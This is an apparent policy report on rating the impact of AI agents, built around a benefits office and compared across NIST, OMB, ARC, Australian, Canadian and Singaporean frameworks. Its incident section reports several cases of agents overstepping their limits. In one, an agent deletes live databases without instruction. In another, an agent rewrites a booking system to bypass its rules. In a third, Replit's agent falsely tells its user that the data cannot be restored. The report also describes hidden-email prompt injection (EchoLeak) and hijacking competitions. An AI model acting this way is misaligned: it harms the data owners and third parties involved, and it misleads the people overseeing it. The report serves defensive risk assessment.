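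ARC still rates the case agent high because it reads regulated data and can email outsiders. That is fair, because moving the payments does not prevent the theft of records. To justify a lower internal level, the office would also have to remove the agent's open web access and free use of email. A separate research agent with no access to claimant records could look up public rules, and a mail component could send standard letters to the address on file. The case agent would then have no direct way to send records to a stranger. The office could give that as its written reason for rating the case agent's other work moderate, while payment proposals would remain high-impact.

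Singapore's framework describes an even stricter separation at Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorization that caps the total transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, performs the sensitive calculations and blocks any action outside the authorization. The agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons the system flagged a case. IMDA says this eliminates the risk of sensitive data leaking from the agent's context, but gives no test results. The agent might still mishandle an expense claim within the cap.

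DTA's *Agentic AI addendum* also requires Australian agencies to narrow each agent's scope and give it a separate identity with its own access privileges.

### When a split is only nominal

A split is nominal if the case agent can still cause the same harm through the payment component. The office can check by supposing that an attacker fully controls the case agent, then listing the payments that the attacker could change. If the list is as long as it was before the split, the case agent should keep its high level. Several mistakes would have this result:

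- The component carries out every proposal without checking it.
- The component checks proposals against case notes, which the case agent can write.
- The component is another AI agent that reads the case agent's explanations, so a planted instruction can pass from one to the other.
- Both parts use the same service account key.
- The case agent can read a mailbox that receives password-reset links for the payment system.

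The mailbox is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the payment process. The fraud unit's agent is another way around the split, because a false case note could still lead it to freeze payments after the case agent had lost its payment credential. To prevent this, the office would have to make the fraud agent ignore case notes or have a person check each hold against other evidence.

Shared equipment can also reduce the savings. Stine and colleagues give a network the highest category of any system it supports. If the payment component used the same model service as the case agent, that service would need a high rating too. This is another reason to build the payment component without a model.

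### Whether safeguards may lower the level

The methods treat safeguards differently partly because their impact levels are meant for different purposes. SP 800-60 generally leaves safeguards out of the rating, while the agent scores count some of them, especially human oversight.

Oversight can change an agent's tier under one method but not another. If staff had to approve everything the original benefits agent did, its autonomy score in Recursive Governance would fall from 4 to 1 and its total from 30 to 12 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15), moving it from the highest tier to the lowest. In ARC, the same change would remove only one of the agent's eight 3s, so its tier would stay high.

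IMDA treats sensitive data, the ability to modify data and the reversibility of actions as factors affecting impact, and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps as a factor affecting likelihood. It lists access to outside systems under both, because that access can leak data and allow attacks.

The best argument for rating inherent impact is that counting safeguards can be circular. Suppose the benefits office adds staff approval and lowers the agent's rating from high to moderate. The next manager sees the moderate rating, decides the agent doesn't need so much approval, and removes the safeguard that justified the rating. An inherent rating would have stayed high, so the manager could have seen why the approval was there.

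The case for residual impact is that an official deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how much harm is still possible with safeguards in place. An office also gets no credit for adding safeguards if the rating ignores them. If two agents have identical permissions but only one has a tested daily limit on payments, it would be strange to treat them as equally ready for use.

The office should record both the inherent level and the residual level. The inherent level should determine the baseline controls and the seniority of the person who approves the agent, and the residual level should inform that person's decision. Removing a permission lowers the inherent level, while adding a filter or an approver lowers only the residual level.

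After the split, the case agent's inherent level can be moderate because the agent no longer has access to the payment system in any ordinary sense. Like a claimant who files a form, it can cause a payment change without having that access. A strict reviewer could object that the payment component's checks are safeguards too, so the inherent level should remain high. The moderate level is justified only if the component makes its own decision using evidence that the case agent can't alter, and the office should write down that assumption.

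### How well human approval works at volume

Suppose the original benefits agent proposes 4,000 payment changes a day, and checking one properly takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours, a full working day for 48 caseworkers. If only 80 of the changes exceed $5,000, one caseworker could review those in just under seven hours.

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the US Agriculture Department, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his agency no longer had the resources or contract support. According to Will, Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and a minimal role. He also wants a good risk management framework, an analysis of the agency's networks, a protected network zone and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection,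 favored keeping humans in the loop. Neither official offered data on how often reviewers catch mistakes.

Rojas's conditions mostly limit what an agent can reach. They suggest a way to do without constant approval, but they don't support a lower rating for an agent with broad permissions, such as the benefits agent. His remarks also show why a level shouldn't depend on approval, since a budget cut could remove the reviewers while the agent's permissions stayed the same.

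Even with enough staff, approval may catch few errors, as it did in Anthropic's study of coding agents. Testers in that study who had already seen 50 or more requests refused least often. A caseworker who spent five minutes on each payment would reach 50 by early afternoon. The comparison is loose, but if 0.5% of the 4,000 daily changes were wrong and caseworkers caught them at the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, about 17 of the 20 wrong changes would go through.

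IMDA recommends measuring how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thinking, but at an error rate of 0.5%, even a perfect reviewer would reject only one change in 200, which is hard to distinguish from rejecting none. The office would probably learn more from response times. If most approvals take eight seconds, reviewers are not opening the file. Testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals would still show most clearly whether they are checking the agent's work.

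The office should still use approvals. The joint guidance from the six cyber agencies calls for keeping them for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In the first version of its framework, in January, IMDA also recommended approvals for high-stakes and irreversible actions, but conceded that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". The office should have caseworkers approve only the largest and least reversible changes, and use fixed limits for the rest. It shouldn't lower even the residual level because of an approval step until it has tested how many errors the reviewers catch.

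### How Australia, Canada and Singapore grade agents

Australian federal agencies record both kinds of rating, but DTA, unlike NIST, has reviewers assume that existing baseline controls are in place when they rate inherent risk. Reviewers leave out only new or additional controls. The rating also combines likelihood with consequence. An agent in an agency with strong standard controls could therefore get a lower inherent rating than the same agent in an agency with weaker ones, which wouldn't happen under FIPS 199.

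The strictest duties depend on the inherent rating. Under DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency with an inherently high-risk use must report it to a senior official and put a board or senior executive in charge of it. After deciding to deploy it, the agency must also report it to DTA and review it at least every 12 months. DTA's *Use case review and next steps* has the agency record the residual rating separately and explain how its safeguards changed the result. Good safeguards can therefore help justify using the agent, but they don't exempt it from oversight by the board or executive.

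Other Australian bodies give residual risk a larger role. According to the WA Government, a project in Western Australia goes to the state's AI advisory board if its risk is still mid-range or higher after mitigation, if it costs more than $5 million, or if it has money from a particular state fund. The federal finance department won't approve any use that remains medium or high risk after safeguards, and it defers deployment when the remaining risk is uncertain, according to a copy of its policy from ANU Cybernetics. Under that policy, the benefits office would have to show that its safeguards reduced the agent's risk to low.

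On June 4, DTA (2026) announced an addendum on agents to the Australian government's AI technical standard. DTA wants controls to be proportionate to how far an agency relies on agents, but the addendum adds no impact levels. In the background to the addendum, DTA suggests human approval in advance for sensitive actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications, and gives no minimum amount. The benefits agent's unapproved changes of $5,000 or less would probably not fit that advice.

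The addendum is less clear about agents that run without supervision. Its background includes a "human-out-of-the-loop" mode, in which people only audit the agent periodically and check a sample of its actions. But under the main requirements, agencies must keep a person either in the loop, approving actions, or on the loop, watching and able to intervene. An agency that wants to rely on audits alone should follow the main requirements, which are stricter.

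The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* rates systems that automate administrative decisions on a four-level scale and gives limited credit for safeguards. An agency answers 65 questions about the project, the system, its data and its effects, which produce a raw impact score of up to 169. Another 41 questions about consultation and mitigation produce a separate score of up to 77. The agency deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, and nothing otherwise.

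This prevents an agency from using good paperwork to get a very harmful system rated as harmless. A system with the highest raw score would still have about 144 points after the deduction. But the all-or-nothing rule is crude. An agency that scored 62 out of 77 for mitigation would get full credit, while one that scored 61 would get none.

For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 to a system that prioritizes work on Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. The mitigation score is too low for a deduction, so the final score is also 30. This puts the system at Level 1, the lowest, which requires no peer review or public notice. That level seems reasonable for software that only helps to order the work, though it may seem too low to claimants whose files stay at the bottom of the pile.

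Singapore's framework has no official levels. IMDA lists factors for impact and likelihood and leaves organizations to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. Organizations can design their own grades, as the drug company MSD did with five levels of agency. MSD's less independent agents go through a light review, while higher-level agents need a technical review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and it won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

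## Checking the level against incidents and experiments

The benefits office has set its agent's level at high, or at moderate for most of the case agent's work if the office goes ahead with the split. To check these levels, the office can rate agents that have already failed and ask whether those ratings would have given their owners enough warning.

For each failed agent, the reviewer writes down what the owner could have known beforehand, mainly the agent's access and its job, and rates the agent from that. The reviewer then compares the rating with the harm and checks whether the safeguards that come with the rating would have prevented or limited it. Rating the agent fairly is hard because a reviewer who knows that a database disappeared will be inclined to rate the impact on availability high. The reviewer also has to consider what could have happened as well as what did, because a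 company that got its data back by luck still had an agent capable of destroying it.

### An email that could extract company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that helps employees find and use their company's information, can read email, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. In January 2025, the security researchers Aim Labs reported a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and if Copilot later retrieved that email during its normal work, the instructions could make it send private data to the attacker.

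The attacker needed no account, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack did have to get past several defenses, including a classifier Microsoft had built to catch prompt injection (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*). The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft fixed it before any known malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The possible harm, which depended on what each company kept in its mail and files, was therefore much larger than the actual harm.

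Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, identifies EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. A company that rated Copilot by its data would probably have assigned at least a moderate level, which is reasonable for a leak of ordinary business records. But the rating would have been the same if Copilot had been unable to read mail from strangers, so it wouldn't have reflected the combination that made the theft possible.

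Microsoft's fix made this attack less likely without reducing what Copilot could read, so a company that had rated Copilot moderate before the fix should have kept that rating.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database had thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

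The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post on the aftermath of AI failures. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and said the deletion "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. An agent may be wrong about whether its actions can be undone, so an office should check by practicing restoring the data.

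PocketOS lost much more in April 2026, when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Rental companies use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses" without it. The OECD summary also mentions significant data loss, but the hosting company, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

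Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a software key on the user's machine. It used the key to send the delete command, though nobody had told it to delete anything. Railway offers keys that work for only one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose.

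Whether anyone could undo the deletion depended on how the command was sent. A person who deleted a database from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the command directly did not. Railway now allows 48 hours for both. Before that change, an inventory with a single row for "delete a database" would have been wrong about one route, so the benefits office should give each route its own row.

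Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season and months of work.

### A waiting list and a forum post

The harm can also fall on someone who has nothing to do with the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented in August on a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. ASD calls this specification gaming, which means achieving a goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

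Losing a place in a gym class is a minor harm, so a low rating seems right. If the assistant had done the same thing to a hospital's surgical waiting list, somebody might have died. The reviewer would also have had to think of the other customers, who don't appear in a list of the user's own data.

The assistant presumably had an ordinary customer's account, yet it got around a rule that applied to ordinary customers. Meta had disclosed another case of failed limits a few days earlier. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that a model accessed the internet during testing, because of a mistake by Meta's evaluation partner, and hacked an outside organization. An inventory should therefore distinguish tested limits from those that exist only in a policy or a diagram.

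In another failure at Meta, which involved no hacking, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information reported, from internal documents, that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong. When an employee followed it, staff had access for almost two hours to company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

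A Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer who followed its advice could have checked the advice first. The Verge replied that a human adviser might have tested the answer before giving it. Either way, the agent didn't need permission to change access to the data, because someone with that permission acted on what it wrote.

### The levels these agents might have received

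The author inferred the levels below from public descriptions of each agent's access. They are not the companies' own ratings. The OMB column shows the level that would apply if the agent's owner were a federal agency.

| Agent | NIST category | High-impact under OMB's test? | ARC tier | Recursive Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | At least moderate | Probably not | High | 2.0, lowest tier |
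| Replit's coding agent | Moderate | No | High | 15.4 to 27.4, middle tier |
| PocketOS's coding agent, without the key in the inventory | Low | No | Medium | 10.6, lowest tier |
| PocketOS's coding agent, with the key in the inventory | High | Probably not | High | 27.4, middle tier |
| Gym assistant | Low | No | High | 6.2, lowest tier |
| Meta's internal agent | Moderate | Probably not | Medium, or high if the reviewer counts public posts | 7.2, lowest tier |

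In the Recursive Governance column, Copilot gets an impact of 1 for looking up information, an autonomy of 2, and a tool score of 2 for its four sources. Its overall score is therefore 0.6 × (1 × 2) + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0. The two coding agents have the same tools and autonomy as the benefits office's coding agent. Replit's score is a range because any impact from 5 to 10 would put it in the middle tier.

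The two PocketOS rows differ only in whether the reviewer found the key. A reviewer who missed it would see a programmer's helper that can damage some test code, but the key lets the agent stop the company's main business, which is a high impact by NIST's definition. Searching the machine for keys would have helped PocketOS more than choosing a different method.

OMB's test, which was designed around government decisions, wouldn't have given a clear warning in any of these cases. An agency that relied on it alone would have applied none of the minimum practices to these agents. The test comes closest to giving one for Meta's agent, since an employee acted on the AI's advice and the result affected people's privacy. But the reviewer would have had to list "answering technical questions about systems that hold user data" as a use and realize that colleagues might follow the answers without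 checking them.

ARC puts every agent that could do serious damage in the high tier, provided the inventory is complete. But it also puts the gym assistant there, because the assistant acts in another organization's system. Recursive Governance puts both the gym assistant and Copilot in its lowest tier, which is correct for the gym assistant but is the worst error in the table for Copilot.

Frontier-model rules help little in judging the impact level here. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably above the EU's compute threshold, but it would have been even if the key had given access only to a test database.

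Each of these failures came from a combination of factors or a consequential action, not from sensitive data alone. EchoLeak combined private data, mail from outsiders and a way to send data out. The two deletions and the change to the waiting list were consequential actions that would have been just as damaging if all the data had been public. In the PocketOS case, a combination made the action possible, because the agent read a file containing a key that let it delete a database. At Meta, the agent's post looked harmless but became dangerous in combination with an employee's permissions.

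### What can be learned from five failures

One case is enough to disprove a general claim. EchoLeak, for example, disproved the claim that an assistant is low-impact just because its job is to look things up. An office can also compare its own agent's access with that of an agent that failed, and ask whether its agent could fail the same way.

But five failures can't show how likely failure is, because nobody knows how many similar agents ran without trouble. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the same problem, even though it describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a reason to look for alarming cases, and even an impartial collector would find only the cases that somebody had noticed and reported.

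Attackers played no part in four of the five cases here, but mistakes may not outnumber attacks by that ratio in general, because people are probably more likely to notice a missing database than a stolen copy of one. The accounts also come largely from people with a stake in how the incidents are described. Crane was a customer who had lost his data, Abdelwahab works for the company that hosted it, and Clayton speaks for Meta.

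A set made up entirely of failures also favors methods that rate everything high. A method that put every agent in the top tier would appear to predict all five cases. Incidents can therefore reveal ratings that are too low but not ratings that are too high. To check for overrating, the office could test the methods on some agents whose worst failure would plainly be trivial, such as one that suggests lunch menus from a public website, and see which methods still rate them as dangerous.

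### Hijacking tests since January 2025

Unlike incident reports, experiments record failed attacks too. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early set that the US government published in January 2025. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, with agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each test, the agent had an ordinary task and came across text with instructions to do something harmful instead.

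The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the US and British governments then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on the office tasks they had kept for the final test. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, banking and Slack environments, which the specialists hadn't used to develop them. The 11% figure had mostly measured how well the model resisted known attacks.

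The testers also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80% rate therefore suggests that the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time while others worked easily.

The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that an average hides this difference, and that a rare success in stealing a lot of data still deserves attention. Suppose planted text could make the benefits agent send a harmless email 90% of the time and send out claimant records 4% of the time. The average success rate would be 47%, which doesn't show what the danger is or how large it is.

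That model is now old, but attackers kept succeeding against later ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. If each attempt on the benefits agent had the same chance, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 30 emails would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − (29/30)³⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a low success rate gives little protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

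A later competition tested 13 frontier models in coding, computer-use and other settings. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common.

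In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, written for the organizer, Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) says the competition tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. Attackers succeeded on every model, so an office can't count on caseworkers to spot a hijacking as it happens. The researchers published the paper on the competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in March, and were by then already preparing a version with results on newer models.

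These tests mostly measure likelihood, so they shouldn't raise or lower an impact level directly. But they support NIST's practice of assuming the failure happens. If skilled people can hijack every model they try, an office has no good reason to rate its agent as though it couldn't be hijacked. The more recent test that Anthropic commissioned had better results, but a successful attack soon followed.

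### Whether agents use more authority than they need

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measured how often agents with real tools misused their permissions when attacked. It tested four models in two modes, with 500 attacks per model in each mode. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last, and 79.05% of the time when it wrote a plan first.

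Planning seems to make it easier for an agent to notice that an instruction doesn't belong to its task, although one of the four models did no better with a plan. Planning would be a sensible precaution for the benefits agent, but it doesn't justify a lower level, because attacks still succeeded about four times in five. The researchers also found that more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they follow complicated instructions better. The competition with 13 models found no consistent pattern of this kind, and it is better evidence on this point because it included more models and human attackers.

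Agents may also use excessive permissions when nobody is attacking them, as PocketOS's agent did. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines whether agents tend to pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. *FORTIS* (2026), a set of tests for the same behavior, identifies some of the reasons. Models tend to choose tools that need fewer details filled in. When a request covers several items, they also tend to choose a tool that works across all of them, even if they could use a narrower tool several times. If a caseworker asked the benefits agent to correct five addresses, the agent might therefore use a tool that can rewrite every record.

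*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which an agent gets six tools, each of which can finish the task alone. In a personnel example, three tools make a change through the normal process, with its checks and audit log. The other three have far more authority and can, for instance, write directly to the employee database. The first call to each normal tool returns a temporary error, while the powerful tools always work, so the agent must either retry or use more authority. In one version, the tool descriptions also label how much authority each tool has.

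The experiment includes a control in which every tool works. An agent choosing at random would pick a powerful tool half the time, so the control shows whether agents prefer powerful tools even when nothing has gone wrong. The error condition is closer to what happened at PocketOS, where an agent trying to fix a problem found a more powerful way to act.

This design measures which tools an agent chooses but not how much damage it does with them. To connect permissions to harm, an experimenter would need to give the same agent narrower and wider access, then compare the worst results. The benefits office could do this on a small scale in a training copy of its systems filled with fake records. It would plant the same instruction in a test email, run the agent once with the account that can open 200,000 records and once with an account that can open 300, and count how many records leaked each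 time. The inventory already lists the maximum for each account, so the most useful result would be a larger leak, which would reveal a route the inventory had missed.

### Testing the benefits agent's level

The PocketOS case supports the office's decision to raise its agent's NIST category from moderate to high. One command took down PocketOS's whole service. The benefits agent would need to make many separate changes to stop most payments, which gives the office more time to notice, but the worst outcome is similar unless something limits the number of changes.

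The moderate level for the case agent is less certain because it depends on the agent having no route to the payment system. PocketOS's owner might have said the same about its coding agent before the agent found the key. The office could ask a tester to log in with the case agent's account and look for working payment credentials in files, mailboxes and saved settings. If the tester finds any, the case agent's level should go back to high until the office has canceled them and repeated the search.

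The Meta incident suggests a second test. The case agent can still write notes and answer questions, so in a training exercise the office could insert a wrong income limit into its answers and count how many caseworkers look up the real figure before acting. If most don't, the case agent can stop payments through the caseworkers, and the daily limit on the payment component won't apply to changes they make themselves.

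## When to categorize the agent again

Tests like these describe the agent on the day the office runs them. A few months later the agent may have a new tool or a newer model, and its level may no longer fit. The level can also go out of date when the agent hasn't changed, if staff give it new work or other agents start using what it writes.

### Which changes each method detects

| Change | NIST category | OMB's test | Model tier | ARC | Recursive Governance |
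|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a tool | Rises only if the tool brings more sensitive information | Changes only if the tool has a new use | Same | May rise | Rises by the tool's points |
| A credential opens more records | Same, unless the reviewer counts records | Same | Same | May rise | Same |
| A new model replaces the old one | Same | Same | May change | Same | Same |
| Another agent relies on the output | May rise | May become high-impact | Same | May rise | Same, unless the reviewer raises the impact score |
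| Staff find a new use | Usually the same | May become high-impact | Same | May rise | May rise |

A switch to a wider credential is easy to miss because the list of tools stays the same. Suppose the benefits agent first used an account that could open one caseworker's 300 files, and the office later gave it the account that opens all 200,000 because caseworkers kept covering for one another. Recursive Governance gives the search tool 0.5 points with either account. ARC's score for blast radius would go up, but the agent's tier was already high because it reads regulated data.

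Security specialists call the gradual buildup of permissions entitlement creep. It is an old problem with human accounts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that agents will make it worse because they try many routes to a goal and may use tools nobody expected. An agent looking for a way to finish its task could well find that it can open a database it doesn't need, which an employee with the same access might never notice.

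Replacing the model doesn't change most of the ratings, since the data and the job are the same. But the office tested the old model, so it should repeat its tests even if the level doesn't change.

In the last two rows of the table, nobody has changed the agent. The fraud unit could set its own agent to read case notes without telling the benefits office. A review that starts only when someone changes the benefits agent would miss this, so the office should require other units to ask before they connect anything to the agent's output.

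### What the existing rules require

OMB's M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that "meaningfully alters the AI's impact" and so makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A large change in context, scope or purpose counts even if the software is the same. The impact assessment for a high-impact use must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and a plan for reassessment after a significant modification. The memo also requires agencies to monitor high-impact uses for changes in the system, its context and its data. The Chief AI Officer must reassess any waiver when conditions change significantly.

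The definition is somewhat circular, because an agency has to reassess the impact to find out whether the change altered it. More seriously, these duties mostly cover uses the agency has already called high-impact. Suppose the office decides at launch that its calendar helper isn't high-impact, and a year later someone lets it reschedule claimants' appeal hearings. The helper has no impact assessment, so it has no reassessment schedule. The agency might catch the change in its annual inventory of AI uses, but possibly many months late.

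Federal security rules have their own triggers for authorization. Agencies reauthorize a system on a schedule or after a significant change to it, and some replace the schedule with continuous monitoring. M-25-21 gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to update their authorization policies where necessary, including "continuous authorizations for AI". The office needs both kinds of trigger because it could otherwise miss a new use of old data that may not look like a change to the system, or a new data source that may not look like a new use.

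ARC has the broadest trigger, in that Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess after any change in an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context, whether or not the change is significant. This avoids the circularity, but the benefits agent already has eight scores of 3, so reassessment can't raise its tier. Reviewers who get the same answer every time will probably stop looking carefully. They should compare the individual scores as well as the tier.

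Small changes can also add up to a significant one, even if none is significant alone. Suppose the calendar helper gets permission to read meeting attachments in March, to send invitations to outsiders in June, and to search the web for venues in September. By September, the helper has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. After each change, the office should therefore compare the helper with the inventory used to set its current level, not just with last month's version.

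### Agents that find tools while running

All these triggers rely on a person making the change, but the Model Context Protocol lets an agent discover tools itself. The agent asks a server for its list of tools, reads their descriptions, and can then call any that look useful.

Periodic review alone isn't enough for such an agent. If the office checks the agent's connections on the first day of each quarter, it will miss a tool that the agent used for ten minutes between reviews. The connection should appear in the logs, but the office might not find it there until after any damage was done.

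In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines after gaining new tools, and how to tell whether the user may see the combined answer. They also asked how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. A reviewer has to answer the same questions to assign an impact level.

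### Limits that work between reviews

The most dependable approach is to set a fixed limit on what the agent can access. The office lists every server, account and type of data the agent may ever use, and enforces the list outside the agent, through network and account controls. It then rates the agent as though it used everything on the list, so the agent can find new tools within the limit without changing its level.

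A rating based on the ceiling of an agent's access will be too high for most of what the agent does on a given day. The agent can also gain access above that ceiling by finding a credential, as PocketOS's coding agent did. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials.

The office could also check permission at each request. The agent would ask to open one claimant's file, for a named caseworker, for the next five minutes, instead of having a standing right to search claimant records. A separate policy program would approve the request only if the claimant was assigned to that caseworker. Several standards support parts of this. Rich Authorization Requests let software ask for narrow permissions, and Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to keep authority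 from growing as one agent passes work to another.

Next Generation Access Control, one of the standards Booth and colleagues are considering, can change the policy in response to an event. The office might use it to withdraw the agent's access to claimant records as soon as it opens a public web page, which would implement the rule David C recommends.

These checks reduce what the agent can open at any moment, but they may not reduce its impact level. For example, 200,000 lookups could each be acceptable but together copy the whole database. The inherent level should therefore cover everything the policy could approve over time, unless a firm limit stops the total from growing. The policy program also can't evaluate a tool that nobody has rated. Sending each unfamiliar request to a person would bring back the problem of tired approvers. NIST compares this problem to attacks that flood someone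 with login notifications until they approve one.

A third approach is to trigger a review automatically when the inventory changes. Whenever someone issues a credential or adds a tool, software compares the agent's permissions with the inventory and blocks the addition until a reviewer has rated it. The office could exempt read-only tools for public data if the agent can already read the open web.

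This works only if the agent has its own identity. If the benefits agent had kept the contracts manager's login, it would have gained new permissions whenever she was promoted, without any change to its own account. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

The benefits office should set the agent's impact level by the ceiling on its access, use checks at each request to limit what it can access at any time, and review the agent whenever someone wants to raise the ceiling. The office should also review the agent at least once a year, because software that monitors permissions won't detect that caseworkers have found a new use for the agent.

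### NIST's work on agent identity

The concept paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. Comments were due by April 2, 2026, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NIST based its August post partly on those responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, which software presents to prove it has permission. A second post on agent identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on October 27.

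The main project has made little further progress. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described it as "potential" in November. The center has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, without deadlines. It wants to eventually publish a practice guide with working examples.

That guide should help the benefits office enforce a ceiling, but it probably won't help the office decide what level to assign, because Booth and colleagues leave the risk assessment, including the impact, to each organization. They would also start with agents inside an organization and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so the first phase wouldn't cover a claimant's own AI assistant writing to the office.

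### Adding a law-enforcement database

Suppose the agency's inspector general keeps a database of open fraud investigations that includes informants' names. The database's confidentiality rating is high because a leak could get an informant killed. Caseworkers ask to have the agent search it before any payment change, so that the office doesn't release money to someone under investigation.

The table shows the effect on the original benefits agent and on the case agent that would remain if the office moved payments to a separate component:

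| | Original agent, before | Original agent, after | Case agent, before | Case agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST category | High | High | Moderate | **High** |
| OMB's test | High-impact for payment changes | **One more high-impact use** | High-impact for payment proposals | **One more high-impact use** |
| Above a compute threshold? | EU only | EU only | EU only | EU only |
| ARC tier | High | High | High | High |
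| Recursive Governance | 30.0, highest tier | 30.2, highest tier | 17.0, middle tier | 17.2, middle tier |

For the original agent, the NIST ratings go from (moderate, high, high) to (high, high, high). The overall level was already high, so an office that recorded only that level would see no change. Recursive Governance adds only 0.2 points (0.4 × 0.5).

The planned use changes the answer to OMB's test, though access alone does not. Fraud detection is a presumed high-impact use, and if the agent holds a payment because of a match, its output is a principal basis for the hold. If the agent estimated how likely each claimant was to commit fraud, it might also fall under the category for risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement.

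The change is also a significant modification of the existing payment use. The impact assessment has to cover what data the AI relies on and whether that data suits the purpose. Its suitability is doubtful here, because being under investigation doesn't make someone ineligible.

Several people would have to agree to the change:

- The inspector general, who controls the database, decides whether the agent gets an account.
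- The official responsible for the agent's security authorization decides whether to reauthorize it with the new ratings.
- The agency's independent reviewer checks the updated impact assessment.
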